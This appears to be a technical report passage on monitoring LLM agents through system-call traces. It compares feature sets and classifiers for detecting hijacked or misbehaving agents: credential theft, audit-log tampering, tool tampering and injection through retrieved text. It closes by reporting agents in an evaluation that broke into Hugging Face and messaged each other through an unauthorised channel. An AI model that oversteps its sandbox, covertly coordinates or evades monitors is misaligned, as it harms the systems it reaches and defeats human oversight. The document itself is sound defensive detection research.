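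Their other test prevents this kind of leakage by holding out a whole family of attacks, together with benign sessions from the same tools. Scores are lower on this test, which may be because the classifier no longer trains on near-copies of the test sessions, because the attacks are less familiar, or both. Holding out some designs while keeping others from the same family in training would separate the two effects. An operator with real data can similarly keep all sessions from one task or incident on the same side of the train-test split, and test on sessions newer than the training data.

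### Agreement between reviewers

If reviewers who work independently give real sessions the same labels, the labels probably mean something. The raw share of agreement can mislead, though. If two reviewers each flag 1% of sessions at random, they agree on 98% of them, because both leave most sessions unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The two random reviewers would have a kappa of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

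The two researchers who inspected the passing runs agreed closely (kappa 0.96) on whether an agent had done anything unrelated to the task. This is encouraging for labelled data, but the conditions made agreement easier. Both reviewers had helped to develop the method and read the same summaries, and the tasks came from a benchmark with clear goals. Real requests are often vaguer, and outsiders might disagree more, for example about the DuckDuckGo search.

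A stronger test would give the same random sample of real sessions to two groups of independent reviewers. One group would see only the system calls, and the other would also see the request and the operator's permissions. If the two groups mostly agreed on the labels, the objection about intent would matter little in practice. If reviewers in the first group agreed with one another but not with the second group, the traces would be consistently misleading. If even reviewers in the second group disagreed with one another, the operator would need to define satisfactory behaviour more clearly before training any classifier.

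The sample has to include sessions that no detector flagged, which Snowflake's review did not. If an operator has 10,000 sessions and a detector flagged 200 of them, reviewers could check all 200 and a random 500 of the other 9,800. Each of the 500 represents 19.6 sessions, so finding two bad sessions among them would suggest that the detector missed about 39 in total. An estimate based on only two cases is very rough, and the operator would need to review several thousand unflagged sessions to make it precise.

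## Which features and models suit system-call sequences

A developer with labelled sessions has to decide what to measure in each trace and which model to fit. Some researchers expect the order of calls to matter most, because reading a key and then contacting a server means something different from contacting the server first, so they fit models that process a trace call by call. Others count the calls, discard most of the order and fit a few hundred small decision trees. Counting has performed better on agent sessions so far, but the published comparisons don't establish whether this is because the order carries little information or because the call-by-call models had too few sessions to learn from it.

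### The same calls in a different order

Suppose that an agent reports its version number to its maker's server, then opens and reads a settings file:

`connect, sendto, openat, read, close`

The credential theft makes the same five calls in a different order: `openat, read, connect, sendto, close`. Only some ways of turning a trace into numbers preserve this difference.

| Representation | Theft | Version report |
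|---|---|---|
| Counts | One of each call | One of each call |
| 2-grams that the other trace lacks | read–connect, sendto–close | sendto–openat, read–close |
| Ratio of `sendto` to `read` | 1 | 1 |
| Arguments | Credentials file, attacker's address | Settings file, maker's address |
| Average of learned embeddings | (0.54, 0.54) | (0.54, 0.54) |

N-grams distinguish the two traces, but one extra call can remove the n-gram that sets them apart. If the thief's program writes a line to its own log between the read and the connection, the trace no longer contains the 2-gram read–connect. Longer n-grams are more specific, but there are far more of them. With 14 kinds of call, there are 196 possible 2-grams and about 105 million possible 7-grams, most of which never occur.

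Developers often weight n-grams by tf-idf, a method from text search. It multiplies the number of times an n-gram occurs in a session by ln(*N* / *d*), where *N* is the number of training sessions and *d* is the number that contain the n-gram. If openat–read occurs in all of 1,000 training sessions, its weight is ln 1 = 0, however often a session repeats it. If read–connect occurs in 50 of them, a session that contains it twice gets 2 × ln 20 = 6.0. The weighting ignores the labels, so an n-gram from an unfamiliar compiler, found in one session, gets a factor of ln 1,000 = 6.9, and the classifier has to learn from the labels that this rare n-gram is harmless.

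Arguments immediately distinguish the theft from the version report, but they are hard to use as features because exact paths and addresses rarely recur. Tool names cause a similar problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that counts calls to each tool seen in training, so a session that uses only new tools is represented by a row of zeros. System-call names are less prone to this problem because the kernel offers a few hundred calls and the list changes slowly. A developer can group paths and addresses into broad categories, such as "credentials file" and "outside address", or count the distinct values.

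King and colleagues built their 57 features mainly from counts. For each of 14 calls, they recorded the number of times it occurs, the logarithm of that number, and the call's share of the trace, which makes 42 features. Another three describe the session's total calls and variety of calls, and four count distinct addresses and paths. The logarithm keeps extreme sessions on a manageable scale by turning 7 program launches into 2.1 and 23,453 into 10.1.

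The remaining eight features combine counts, mostly by dividing one by another. One feature is the number of writes or the number of deletions, whichever is smaller. A session that writes 200 times and deletes 180 files scores 180, while a build that writes 200 times and deletes nothing scores 0. This feature detects a pattern of writing and cleaning up without using the order of the calls, but it doesn't show whether the agent deleted the files it wrote.

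A learned embedding represents each call as a short list of numbers adjusted during training. The calls `clone` and `clone3` both create processes, so training can give them similar numbers, whereas counts treat them as unrelated. The averages in the table assume that `openat` is (1, 0), `read` is (1, 0.2), `connect` is (0, 1), `sendto` is (0.2, 1) and `close` is (0.5, 0.5). Averaging again loses the order of the calls, so a model has to process the embeddings in sequence to use that order.

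### How each family of models processes a trace

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training sessions and scores a new session by the labels of the most similar ones. If four of the five nearest sessions are non-satisfactory, the score is 0.8. The method needs no fitting and can work with few examples. But it compares each new session with every stored one, and irrelevant features distort the distances.

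The two-class support vector machine draws a boundary between satisfactory and non-satisfactory sessions, as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. The linear version gives each feature a weight, as logistic regression does. A similarity function such as the Gaussian kernel allows the boundary to curve, which helps when a feature is suspicious only in combination with another.

Boosted trees learn such combinations directly. One tree might test whether a session launched more than 63 programs and, if so, whether it contacted more than three outside addresses. Each result leads to another test or to a number that the tree adds to the score. The next tree corrects the errors that remain. King and colleagues used XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, with 200 trees, each up to six tests deep. The trees handle extreme values well, because 64 launches and 23,453 launches give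 the same result on the first test.

TabPFN also takes a table of features, but its developers have already trained it on many other tables. The operator supplies the labelled sessions together with a new one, and TabPFN predicts the new session's label without further training.

Other models take the sequence of calls as input. For supervised use, a developer can fit one hidden Markov model to satisfactory traces and another to non-satisfactory ones, then compare the probabilities they assign to a new trace. With 40 hidden states, fitting considers up to 40 × 40 = 1,600 possible moves between states for each call, and repeats this calculation over all the traces many times.

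A recurrent network, such as an LSTM or the simpler gated recurrent unit, updates a list of numbers after every call. After `openat, read`, the list might encode that the program has read a credentials file, so a later `connect` raises the score even if a hundred other calls come in between. A convolutional network slides learned patterns along the trace and keeps the strongest match for each. The patterns work like n-grams but can still match when a call differs. Each pattern covers only a short stretch of the trace, so the network needs several layers to link distant calls.

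Transformers compare every call with every other call, so they can link a read at the start of a session to an upload at the end. But a trace of 3,500 calls produces 12.25 million pairs in each layer, so developers cut the trace into windows or shorten it.

A small language model can classify a written summary of the trace instead. King and colleagues used summaries of at most about 1,500 tokens, which gave the number of events, the count of each call and the number of distinct paths, and listed the addresses contacted and the temporary files used. They fine-tuned the models to answer "benign" or "malicious" and used the relative probability of the two words as the score. To save memory, they kept the original weights fixed and trained 120 to 168 million added ones, whereas logistic regression on their 57 features would have 58 weights, including the constant.

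The training task also determines how much a sequence model can learn from a given number of sessions. An average ACE session provides around 3,500 training examples for a model that predicts the next call, one per call, but only one for a model that predicts the session's label. That label doesn't identify which calls mattered, so the model has to learn this as well.

### Hidden Markov models and LSTMs

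The dispute over model complexity started in 1999, when Warrender and colleagues compared window matching with RIPPER's rules and hidden Markov models. The hidden Markov model was slightly more accurate, but hardly enough to justify its much longer training.

Kim, Yi and colleagues argued in *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method* (2016) that Markov models were too limited because they predict the next call from a finite number of earlier ones. This criticism fits a plain Markov chain better than a hidden Markov model, whose state can carry information from further back. But the state of a 40-state hidden Markov model can take only 40 values, while an LSTM carries hundreds of numbers from one call to the next.

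Kim and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next call in normal traces, then scored each new trace by how improbable its calls were, on average, under the model. They mainly used ADFA-LD, training on 833 normal traces and testing on 4,372 normal and 746 attack traces. They also used two older collections, one with only 41 attack traces and the other, from the printing program lpr, with 2,002 traces of a single type of attack.

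One detector combines three networks to reduce false alarms: one with a single layer of 200 cells, one with a single layer of 400, and one with two layers of 400. For each network, it subtracts the median anomaly score of the normal training traces from the new trace's score. It leaves positive differences unchanged, divides negative ones by 1,000, and averages the results. If the differences are −0.8, −0.8 and +0.5, a plain average gives −0.37, while this method gives +0.17. A network that rates a trace as ordinary therefore can't cancel another network's alarm. A trace gets a very low score only if every network rates it as more ordinary than the median.

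A single LSTM layer with 400 cells and 400 inputs has about 1.28 million weights, many more than the 833 traces. Training it to predict the next call makes learning from so few traces feasible, because each trace supplies hundreds of examples. It also makes the LSTM a one-class model, like window matching.

King and colleagues tried the same kind of LSTM on agent sessions and got an AUROC of 0.517, barely better than chance. They attribute this to the sessions being short and using many tools, whereas earlier research monitored long-running programs. The scoring may also have contributed, because averaging surprise over a whole session can hide a short theft.

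### Summary features and raw sequences in ACE

King and colleagues provide the broadest comparison on agents. In the version below, every attack type in the test data also appears in the training data.

| Detector | Input from system calls | AUROC, system calls alone | AUROC, system calls and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falco's default rules | Raw events | 0.565 | – |
| Three general-purpose LLM judges | Written summary | 0.755–0.783 | 0.831–0.847 |
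| Neural network trained from scratch | 57 features | 0.781 | 0.897 |
| Transformer for tables, trained from scratch | 57 features | 0.796 | 0.900 |
| AdaBoost, an older boosted-tree method | 57 features | 0.905 | 0.975 |
| XGBoost | 57 features | 0.931 | 0.988 |
| TabPFN | 57 features | 0.952 | 0.986 |
| Three fine-tuned small language models | Written summary | 0.967–0.977 | 0.984–0.994 |

Falco's rules did badly because they describe suspicious activity on servers, where a new shell or a hidden temporary file may be a sign of a break-in. Claude Code produces both in ordinary work. Every session in the corpus, benign or malicious, triggered at least one rule, so King and colleagues ranked sessions by the number of different rules they triggered to calculate an AUROC.

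Complexity alone didn't help either. Both networks trained from scratch did much worse than XGBoost on the same features. King and colleagues attribute this to the small corpus and to features with extreme values, which trees handle better. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, since the 16 versions they tried of the simpler network differed by only 0.011. TabPFN is also a neural network, but it had already been trained on other tables.

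The fine-tuned language models made the fewest ranking errors. On system calls alone, XGBoost put about 69 in 1,000 pairs of malicious and benign sessions in the wrong order, compared with about 23 for the best language model. With the text added, the gap almost disappeared, and XGBoost scored slightly higher than one of the three language models. Leakage between sessions of the same attack design may inflate all these scores.

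The language models also had more information than XGBoost, because their summaries listed addresses and temporary file names in full, while XGBoost had only a count of each. King and colleagues sent all their staged thefts to addresses from three ranges reserved for documentation, which real services don't use. A model that learned to recognise those addresses would score well in the laboratory but fail to detect thefts sent to ordinary addresses.

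A masking test suggests that the best language model's advantage over XGBoost depends largely on outside addresses and unusual file names. On families of attack absent from training, the language model scored 0.922 with the full summary, while XGBoost scored 0.750 on system calls. When King and colleagues replaced those addresses and names with placeholders and retrained the language model, it scored 0.759. Masking also removes useful information, such as which server an agent contacted, so not all of the drop is an artefact. But the test provides little evidence that the language model uses system-call counts better than XGBoost does.

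King and colleagues ran four models of the raw sequence, only on the harder test with absent families. These were the LSTM, the multiple-instance transformer, which keeps the order within each window, and two set transformers, which process all the calls but ignore their order. The four scored between 0.517 and 0.578, well below XGBoost's 0.750 and the 0.836 of a transformer that received the written summary.

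The summary probably helps because malicious sessions in ACE differ mainly in extreme totals, such as thousands of program launches. The summary provides these totals directly, while a model that receives the raw calls has to learn to count them, and a model that scores short windows never receives the total. The summary also includes the addresses and file names, so the 0.836 can't be attributed to counting alone.

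King and colleagues' transformer results don't show whether order is useful here, because all three models scored close to chance and so learned little. The paper's conclusion that order adds nothing a model without order can't recover is therefore too strong. It rests on the order-preserving transformer doing no better than the two set transformers. Adding n-grams to the XGBoost features would test the value of order directly, but the 57 features include none.

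They also tested three LLM judges, without labelled examples, on four written versions of the trace. The judges averaged 0.669 with the summary and 0.583 with the full chronological log. The log contained everything in the summary and more, so the lower score came from the judges' difficulty in using it. One judge did best with a third version, a list of distinct events with their counts. A developer who wants an LLM judge to consider system calls should therefore test a shorter version before paying to use the full log.

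### Longer patterns and overlapping processes

A comparison of n-gram lengths gives more direct evidence about the order of calls. In *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,309 samples of ordinary Linux use and 329 attacks, including malware. None involved AI agents. The researchers trained four classifiers on n-grams of each length from 1 to 7, where length 1 means plain counts of individual calls.

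The scores here are F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On the raw traces, all four classifiers did best with counts of single calls. XGBoost's F1 fell from 0.925 with single calls to 0.731 with 7-grams, and that of nearest neighbours fell from 0.909 to 0.207. The number of distinct n-grams in the training data rose from about 4,900 at length 2 to about 297,000 at length 7, far too many to weight reliably from 1,638 samples. XGBoost's training time also rose, from 0.9 to 34 seconds.

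Tao and colleagues argue that the problem is overlapping activity rather than order itself. If a compiler runs during a theft, its calls are mixed in with the thief's, and the n-grams then depend partly on chance timing. They therefore regrouped the calls by the file, connection or other resource involved. This takes some work because the number that identifies an open file can change when a program copies it, and one program can pass it to another.

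| N-gram length | XGBoost, raw | XGBoost, regrouped | Nearest neighbours, raw | Nearest neighbours, regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 0.854 | 0.924 | 0.441 | 0.850 |
| 5 | 0.756 | 0.902 | 0.293 | 0.523 |
| 7 | 0.731 | 0.874 | 0.207 | 0.368 |

Results for the longer n-grams recovered after regrouping, so overlap had caused much of their poor performance. But XGBoost's best result after regrouping, 0.924 with 3-grams, only equalled plain counts from the raw trace. Judging by the recall figures, each test set had just over 90 attacks, so small differences in the table mean little.

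Regrouping calls by resource also splits up the toy theft. The credentials file gets `openat, read, close` and the connection gets `connect, sendto`, so the read–connect pair disappears. Tao and colleagues restore the link by first combining the resources that each process used, with more weight on the informative ones, and then combining related processes with a graph neural network, which passes information between connected items. The second step matters when one program reads credentials and another sends them. Removing either step lowered F1 by about 11 percentage points.

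The complete system reached an F1 of 0.986, while tf-idf-weighted n-grams reached 0.885, the lowest of the five methods compared. This shows that relations between calls can help once a detector knows which process and file each call belongs to. But the system adds several things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to call order alone. The same approach might help with agents because they start so many processes, but it needs to be tested on agent sessions.

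### Evidence that no model can supply

A better model can't recover information missing from its input. In the tests with familiar attacks, King and colleagues averaged the scores of ten detectors for each of 12 types of attack. The weaker detectors lower the averages, so the differences between columns are more informative than the averages themselves.

| Type of attack | System calls | Text records | Both |
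|---|---|---|---|
| Theft through logging | 0.976 | 0.586 | 0.970 |
| Tampering with audit logs | 0.932 | 0.608 | 0.954 |
| Changes to a tool's declared inputs | 0.844 | 0.672 | 0.867 |
| Direct reading of credentials | 0.882 | 0.876 | 0.978 |
| Injection through retrieved text | 0.703 | 0.906 | 0.927 |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 0.701 | 0.687 | 0.834 |

In theft through logging, the transcript records neither the reading of the credentials nor the copying of them into a log, so the text is almost useless for detection. Injection through retrieved text mainly changes the content the agent reads and writes, and the system calls look ordinary. Using both system calls and text gave the highest average for 11 of the 12 types, including direct reading of credentials, where each was already fairly good alone. The figures for tampering with audit logs come from only 11 malicious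 sessions.

Adding the text to the system calls raised XGBoost's score by 0.057, from 0.931 to 0.988. Replacing XGBoost with the best fine-tuned language model, still on system calls alone, raised the score by 0.046, though some of that gain may come from the model recognising addresses. A developer who can record the text would do well to add it before buying processors for a larger model.

Zavrak (2026) found similar results for tool calls in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. The study used 4,402 sessions from the RAS-Eval benchmark, 3,797 of them attacked. The attacks replaced a tool's arguments, falsified its response, or both. One type of graph neural network had an AUROC of 0.640 with tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments, and 0.917 with embeddings of the arguments and responses. The attacks changed the contents of the calls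 but mostly left the choice of tools unchanged, so the tool names were of little help in detecting them.

Zavrak also compared models on those embeddings. XGBoost scored 0.975, a random forest (another ensemble of decision trees) 0.974, logistic regression 0.917, and a neural network without a graph 0.896. All four received the average and maximum of each embedding value over the session, which discards the order of the calls. The graph networks used links between consecutive calls and between calls that shared data, but they scored only 0.891 to 0.917. On another benchmark, ATBench, where the typical session had two or three tool calls, the random forest scored highest at 0.784, and the best graph network scored 0.762.

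These results favour simple models, but the task may have been easier because classifiers could partly rely on one language model's writing style. Every attacked session in RAS-Eval came from the same model, while the benign sessions came from eight. Zavrak found no such clue in the tool names and lengths, but couldn't rule one out in the text.

Embeddings also capture changes to paths and addresses poorly, because replacing one file path with another barely moves the embedding of a long command. In one test run, a graph network's recall was 0.869 when an attack changed both arguments and responses, but only 0.368 when it changed just the arguments. A detector needs a separate feature for these details, such as whether the path matches the one in the user's request.

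Text can also contain clues unrelated to the agent's conduct. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* includes a tf-idf classifier whose input is the full text of every step, including injected instructions. Such a classifier can learn the phrases an attacker often uses without learning whether the agent obeyed them. System calls help here because they record what the agent did after it received the instructions.

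### Choosing a model

The number of labels limits the choice of model. Zavrak trained a graph network on different shares of the labels in RAS-Eval and tested it on tasks absent from training. With 1% of the labels, or about 35 sessions, its AUROC was 0.584. It rose to 0.800 with 10%, 0.929 with half and 0.944 with all of them. Training the network first on unlabelled benign sessions didn't help, and that version scored 0.686 with 10% of the labels.

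No study has measured where one family of models begins to outperform another on agents' system calls. The table gives reasonable starting points based on the results so far, and its data amounts are rough.

| Labelled data | Trace | Speed and equipment | Model to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory sessions only | One program with repetitive behaviour | Immediate verdict on an ordinary processor | Window matching |
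| Satisfactory sessions only | One program with small variations in behaviour | Long training, fairly quick scoring | Hidden Markov model |
| A few dozen bad sessions | Any length, reduced to a few counts | Immediate verdict on an ordinary processor | Logistic regression, linear support vector machine or nearest neighbours |
| Hundreds to a few thousand sessions | Thousands of calls, reduced to summary features | Fast training and scoring on an ordinary processor | XGBoost |
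| Hundreds to a few thousand sessions | The same | Slower scoring is acceptable | TabPFN |
| A few thousand sessions | A written summary of up to about 1,500 tokens | Graphics processor for training and scoring | Fine-tuned small language model |
| Tens of thousands of sessions or more | Calls separated by process or resource | Graphics processor, with cost rising with length | Recurrent, convolutional or transformer network |

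XGBoost on summary features is a sensible default for an operator with a few thousand labelled agent sessions. A model that needs more compute should replace it only if it performs better on the same sessions, with identifying addresses masked and no task or attack design appearing in both the training and test sets.

To measure what order contributes, researchers could train a sequence model on the original traces, then train it again on traces with the calls randomly shuffled within each session. Shuffling doesn't change how often each call appears, so a model that scores equally well on both versions gains nothing from order. The original model would first have to score well above chance, which the raw-sequence models in ACE did not. Repeating the test with calls shuffled only within each process would help separate the order of a program's own calls from how processes overlap.

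Next, they would train XGBoost on the summary features alone, then add n-grams from the raw trace, and then n-grams from each process or resource. If only the last addition improved the results, overlap would explain much of why sequences have performed poorly. If neither addition helped, even on pairs of sessions like the theft and the version report, n-grams would be failing at the task that justifies using them.

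The training set's size also has to vary, perhaps from 500 to 50,000 sessions. Supporters of sequence models would expect them to keep improving with more data after count-based models level off. If sequence models still performed worse at 50,000 sessions, few operators would have enough labelled data to make the added complexity worthwhile.

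## Misbehaviour that is absent from the training data

More labelled sessions improve a classifier only on the kinds of misbehaviour they contain. Agents keep getting new tools and tasks, so some future misbehaviour will belong to a family (a group of behaviours that work similarly) that no reviewer has labelled. The central dispute about supervised training is whether it helps detect such families. Supporters expect new families to share a lot with old ones, such as reading private data and then opening a connection. Critics expect new families to differ in ways the labelled examples don't cover, so they prefer to model normal behaviour.

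### What the test error leaves out

Suppose that a classifier has learned this score from thefts and satisfactory sessions:

score = 3 × external connections + 2 × credential reads − 4

The classifier flags a session if its score is above 0. A theft with two connections and one credential read scores 6 + 2 − 4 = 4. A session that wrongly deletes 1,000 files, without connecting anywhere or reading credentials, scores −4, the same as an ordinary edit, so the classifier misses it. The formula ignores deletions because they didn't help distinguish the two labels in the training data, where no session deleted more than five files.

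A simple one-class rule would count each type of action in a session and flag the session if any count exceeded the highest in the satisfactory training sessions. For example, if none of those sessions made more than one external connection, read any credentials or deleted more than five files, the rule would flag any session that did one of these things.

| Session | Connections | Credential reads | Files deleted | Score | Classifier | One-class rule |
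|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 | Passes it | Passes it |
| Familiar theft | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Flags it | Flags it |
| Unauthorised cryptocurrency mining | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Flags it | Flags it |
| Wrongful deletion | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | −4 | Passes it | Flags it |
| Clean-up that the user requested | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | −4 | Passes it | Flags it |

The training data contained neither cryptocurrency mining nor wrongful deletion. The classifier catches the mining only because mining, like data theft, involves contacting outside servers. The classifier's boundary depends on the families in its training data, so a new family may fall on either side. The one-class rule catches both new families but also flags the legitimate clean-up, which has the same system-call counts as the wrongful deletion and differs only in what the user requested.

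A low error on the test set gives no warning of this. Overall recall is an average over the families in the test set:

recall = π₁*r*₁ + π₂*r*₂ + …

Here π is a family's share of the non-satisfactory test sessions and *r* is the recall on that family. If three families have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and recalls of 95%, 90% and 85%, overall recall is 91.5%. A fourth family that is absent from the test set has a share of zero, so the classifier's recall on it does not affect this figure. If that family came to make up a fifth of all misbehaviour and the classifier missed every case, overall recall would drop to 73.2%.

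The test set can't show which of two classifiers would better detect misbehaviour that is absent from the training data. A second classifier could use the same formula but add 0.01 for every deleted file beyond the fifth. It would agree with the first on every training and test session, but it would give the wrongful deletion a score of 5.95 and flag it. Whether the deletion is flagged therefore depends on the developer's choice of features and model.

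The error can also go the other way. If satisfactory sessions contained slightly more file deletions than thefts did, logistic regression might learn a weight of −0.01 for each deletion. A session with 1,000 deletions would then score −14, so deleting more files would make a session look more satisfactory. Decision trees don't extrapolate like this, but a tree that never tests the number of deletions ignores them.

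### Anomaly detection as classification against a background

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) showed that a one-class model relies on an often unstated assumption about misbehaviour.

A common idea is that anomalies are cases in regions where normal data are thin. Making "thin" precise requires comparing the normal data with a reference distribution, μ, which spreads sessions over all the possibilities in some chosen way. For a session *x*, let *h*(*x*) be how many times as common such sessions are in the normal data as under μ. The session is anomalous if *h*(*x*) is at most a threshold ρ.

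Next, imagine a classification problem with two labels. A session comes from the normal data with probability *s* = 1 / (1 + ρ) and has the label "normal". Otherwise it comes from the background and has the label "background". By Bayes' rule, the probability that a session with features *x* is normal is

*P*(normal | *x*) = *s* *h*(*x*) / (*s* *h*(*x*) + 1 − *s*)

This is above one half exactly when *h*(*x*) is above (1 − *s*) / *s*, which equals ρ. The best classifier for the imagined problem therefore has the same boundary as the definition of an anomaly. Steinwart and colleagues also proved that a method approaches the correct boundary if and only if its classification error approaches the lowest possible.

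The choice of background can change the verdict. Suppose that 1% of satisfactory sessions delete between 100 and 999 files, and that the threshold ρ is 0.05. One developer uses the raw number of deletions and spreads the background evenly from 0 to 9,999. Another uses the logarithm of that number and spreads the background evenly over the four ranges 1–9, 10–99, 100–999 and 1,000–9,999.

| Background | Share with 100–999 deletions | *h* | *P*(normal) | Verdict |
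|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the raw count | 9% | 0.11 | 0.69 | Normal |
| Even over the logarithm | 25% | 0.04 | 0.44 | Anomalous |

The satisfactory sessions and the threshold are the same in both cases. Steinwart and colleagues note that many popular methods, including nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly use an even background. A developer who takes logarithms to shrink extreme counts may therefore change the definition of an anomaly, perhaps without realising it.

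The second class in the proof is the background, which covers possibilities that no one has observed. A supervised classifier's second class contains only the misbehaviour that somebody has labelled, so the result doesn't make a classifier trained on known thefts an anomaly detector. Both approaches rely on an assumption about unseen cases. The supervised classifier works if new misbehaviour resembles the old in the features that matter. The one-class model works if new misbehaviour falls where satisfactory sessions are rare relative to the chosen background, and if few harmless sessions fall there.

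The theory also supports a practical method, in which a developer draws artificial sessions from the background, labels them as anomalies and trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from real ones. Other researchers had already used this method as a heuristic, and Steinwart and colleagues justified it, provided that the background is well chosen and the classifier suits that choice. The same approach lets a developer compare one-class models without labelled misbehaviour, by measuring how many satisfactory sessions each model flags and how much of the background it accepts as normal. However, this comparison only identifies the model that best detects departures from normal, and does not establish whether those departures are harmful.

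### New attacks in the 1998 evaluation

An early large test of detectors on unfamiliar attacks gave mixed results. In 1998 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began evaluating the intrusion detectors it was funding. Lincoln Laboratory at MIT simulated a network with thousands of computers and hundreds of users. It gave research teams labelled training data, then two weeks of unlabelled test data containing 114 attacks of 38 types, some of them absent from the training data. *A Study in Using Neural Networks for Anomaly and Misuse Detection* (Ghosh and Schwartzbard, 1999) summarised the results.

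Most of the systems reliably caught attacks that had occurred in the training data. On new attacks, the results depended on the category.

| Category | Detection of new attacks |
|---|---|
| Probing a network for weaknesses | About as good as for old attacks |
| Gaining root privileges from an ordinary account | About as good as for old attacks |
| Making a service unusable | Roughly 20% for the three best network-based systems |
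| Gaining access to an account from outside | Under 10% for the three best network-based systems |

The difference probably arises because a new attack can leave familiar traces. Most ways of probing a network involve contacting many machines or ports, so a detector that recognises one probe may recognise another. But outsiders can break into an account through many unrelated flaws, so learning to recognise one break-in may not help a detector much with another.

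The results are only a rough guide to trained classifiers, because most of the systems matched network traffic against descriptions of known attacks. Ghosh and Schwartzbard thought the main weakness of this approach was that even a slight variation on an attack could escape detection. They proposed neural networks that would generalise from past examples, and built one detector that learned the normal behaviour of programs and another that learned their behaviour under attack. They still considered anomaly detection essential for attacks that nobody had anticipated.

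### Held-out families in ACE

King and colleagues ran the most relevant test on agents. They trained on six of ACE's seven attack families, which include credential theft, resource exhaustion and command injection, tested on the seventh, and averaged the AUROCs over all seven choices of held-out family. The table compares these averages with the results on familiar attacks.

| Detector | Evidence | Familiar attacks | Absent family |
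|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | System calls | 0.931 | 0.750 |
| XGBoost | Text | 0.922 | 0.703 |
| XGBoost | Both | 0.988 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | System calls | 0.952 | 0.777 |
| TabPFN | Text | 0.933 | 0.633 |
| TabPFN | Both | 0.986 | 0.874 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | System calls | 0.977 | 0.922 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 0.925 | 0.688 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.984 | 0.791 |

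On system calls, XGBoost ranked 69 in 1,000 pairs of sessions wrongly when the attack families were in its training data, and 250 when they were not. For Llama, a small language model from Meta, the errors rose from 23 to 78. Both remained well above chance, which suggests that labels have some value for detecting new families. But XGBoost's errors more than tripled, so its accuracy on familiar attacks would badly mislead an operator who expected unfamiliar ones.

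Detectors that used only text lost the most performance on absent families. This may be because families differ more in wording than in their effects on the machine, and a detector trained on text can learn the wording. Adding text to system calls still helped XGBoost and TabPFN on absent families, but it clearly hurt Llama. King and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that Llama learned details of the training text that did not carry over.

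The averages are also uncertain. XGBoost's average AUROC of 0.750 has a standard error of about 0.08, and each family counts equally even though the smallest has 35 malicious sessions and the largest has 508. AUROC measures only how sessions are ranked, but an operator also needs a threshold. If malicious sessions from a new family all scored between 0.3 and 0.4, and satisfactory sessions all scored below 0.2, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 chosen to suit the known families would miss every malicious session from the new one.

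ACE also directly compares the two sides of the dispute, but the comparison is weak. The LSTM that modelled normal calls scored barely above chance on this test, far below XGBoost, even though a one-class model should have the advantage on unfamiliar families. However, the LSTM's scoring method may have lowered its result. A one-class support vector machine with XGBoost's 57 features would be a fairer comparison and would take little compute to train.

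### What the held-out families still share

Training data can have much in common with a family of misbehaviour that was left out of it. All seven families in ACE include attacks through tampered tools, so the training data for a classifier trained on six of them already includes attacks that reach the agent this way. The same researchers also staged every session, using the same agent, container design and simulated network. A new family in real use wouldn't share these circumstances with the training data.

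Some features that the attack families share are useful signs of misbehaviour. If several kinds of attack write hidden temporary files or contact unfamiliar servers, a classifier should learn that. But these signs are hard to distinguish from the habits of the people who built the dataset, such as their choice of addresses and file names.

King and colleagues addressed this with a masking test on Llama. In the system-call summaries, they replaced every outside address with one placeholder and used another for every temporary path except the main temporary folder and Claude Code's own files. They kept the counts and the number and order of items in each list the same.

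| Summaries in training | Summaries in testing | AUROC on absent families | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.922 | 0.887–0.958 |
| Original | Masked | 0.620 | 0.551–0.690 |
| Masked | Masked | 0.759 | 0.686–0.836 |

The fall to 0.620 shows that the original model relied heavily on the identifiers, although part of the fall may be because the model had not seen placeholders before. Retraining removes that problem but recovers less than half of the loss, so much of Llama's apparent ability to recognise new families may have come from addresses and paths that recur across families.

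The file paths may matter more than the addresses. King and colleagues ran a Falco rule that detects connections to the reserved address ranges used in their staged thefts, and it fired in only 2.7% of malicious sessions and in no benign ones. A model that relied only on those addresses could not have reached 0.922. Masking the addresses and the paths separately would show how much each contributed.

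The 0.759 is the better estimate of what Llama can do with counts alone, but it doesn't measure how much novelty lowered the score, because the researchers didn't repeat the test on familiar attacks with masked summaries.

A similar question about what counts as unseen arises with LLM judges. King and colleagues gave three Qwen models 14 labelled examples in the prompt. The examples covered all seven families in one version and left out the family being tested in the other. The results on the same sessions, using system calls and text together, were as follows.

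| Judge | Family left out of the examples | All families in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.832 | 0.842 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.725 | 0.811 |

The largest model gained almost nothing from examples that covered the family. But the prompt also described common attacks in general terms, and the model had probably read about many of them in its original training. The family was missing only from the examples. Language models have an advantage over decision trees here, because someone can describe a new attack to them before anybody has a labelled trace of it. The comparison doesn't test misbehaviour that nobody has yet described.

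### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had taken part and exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel.

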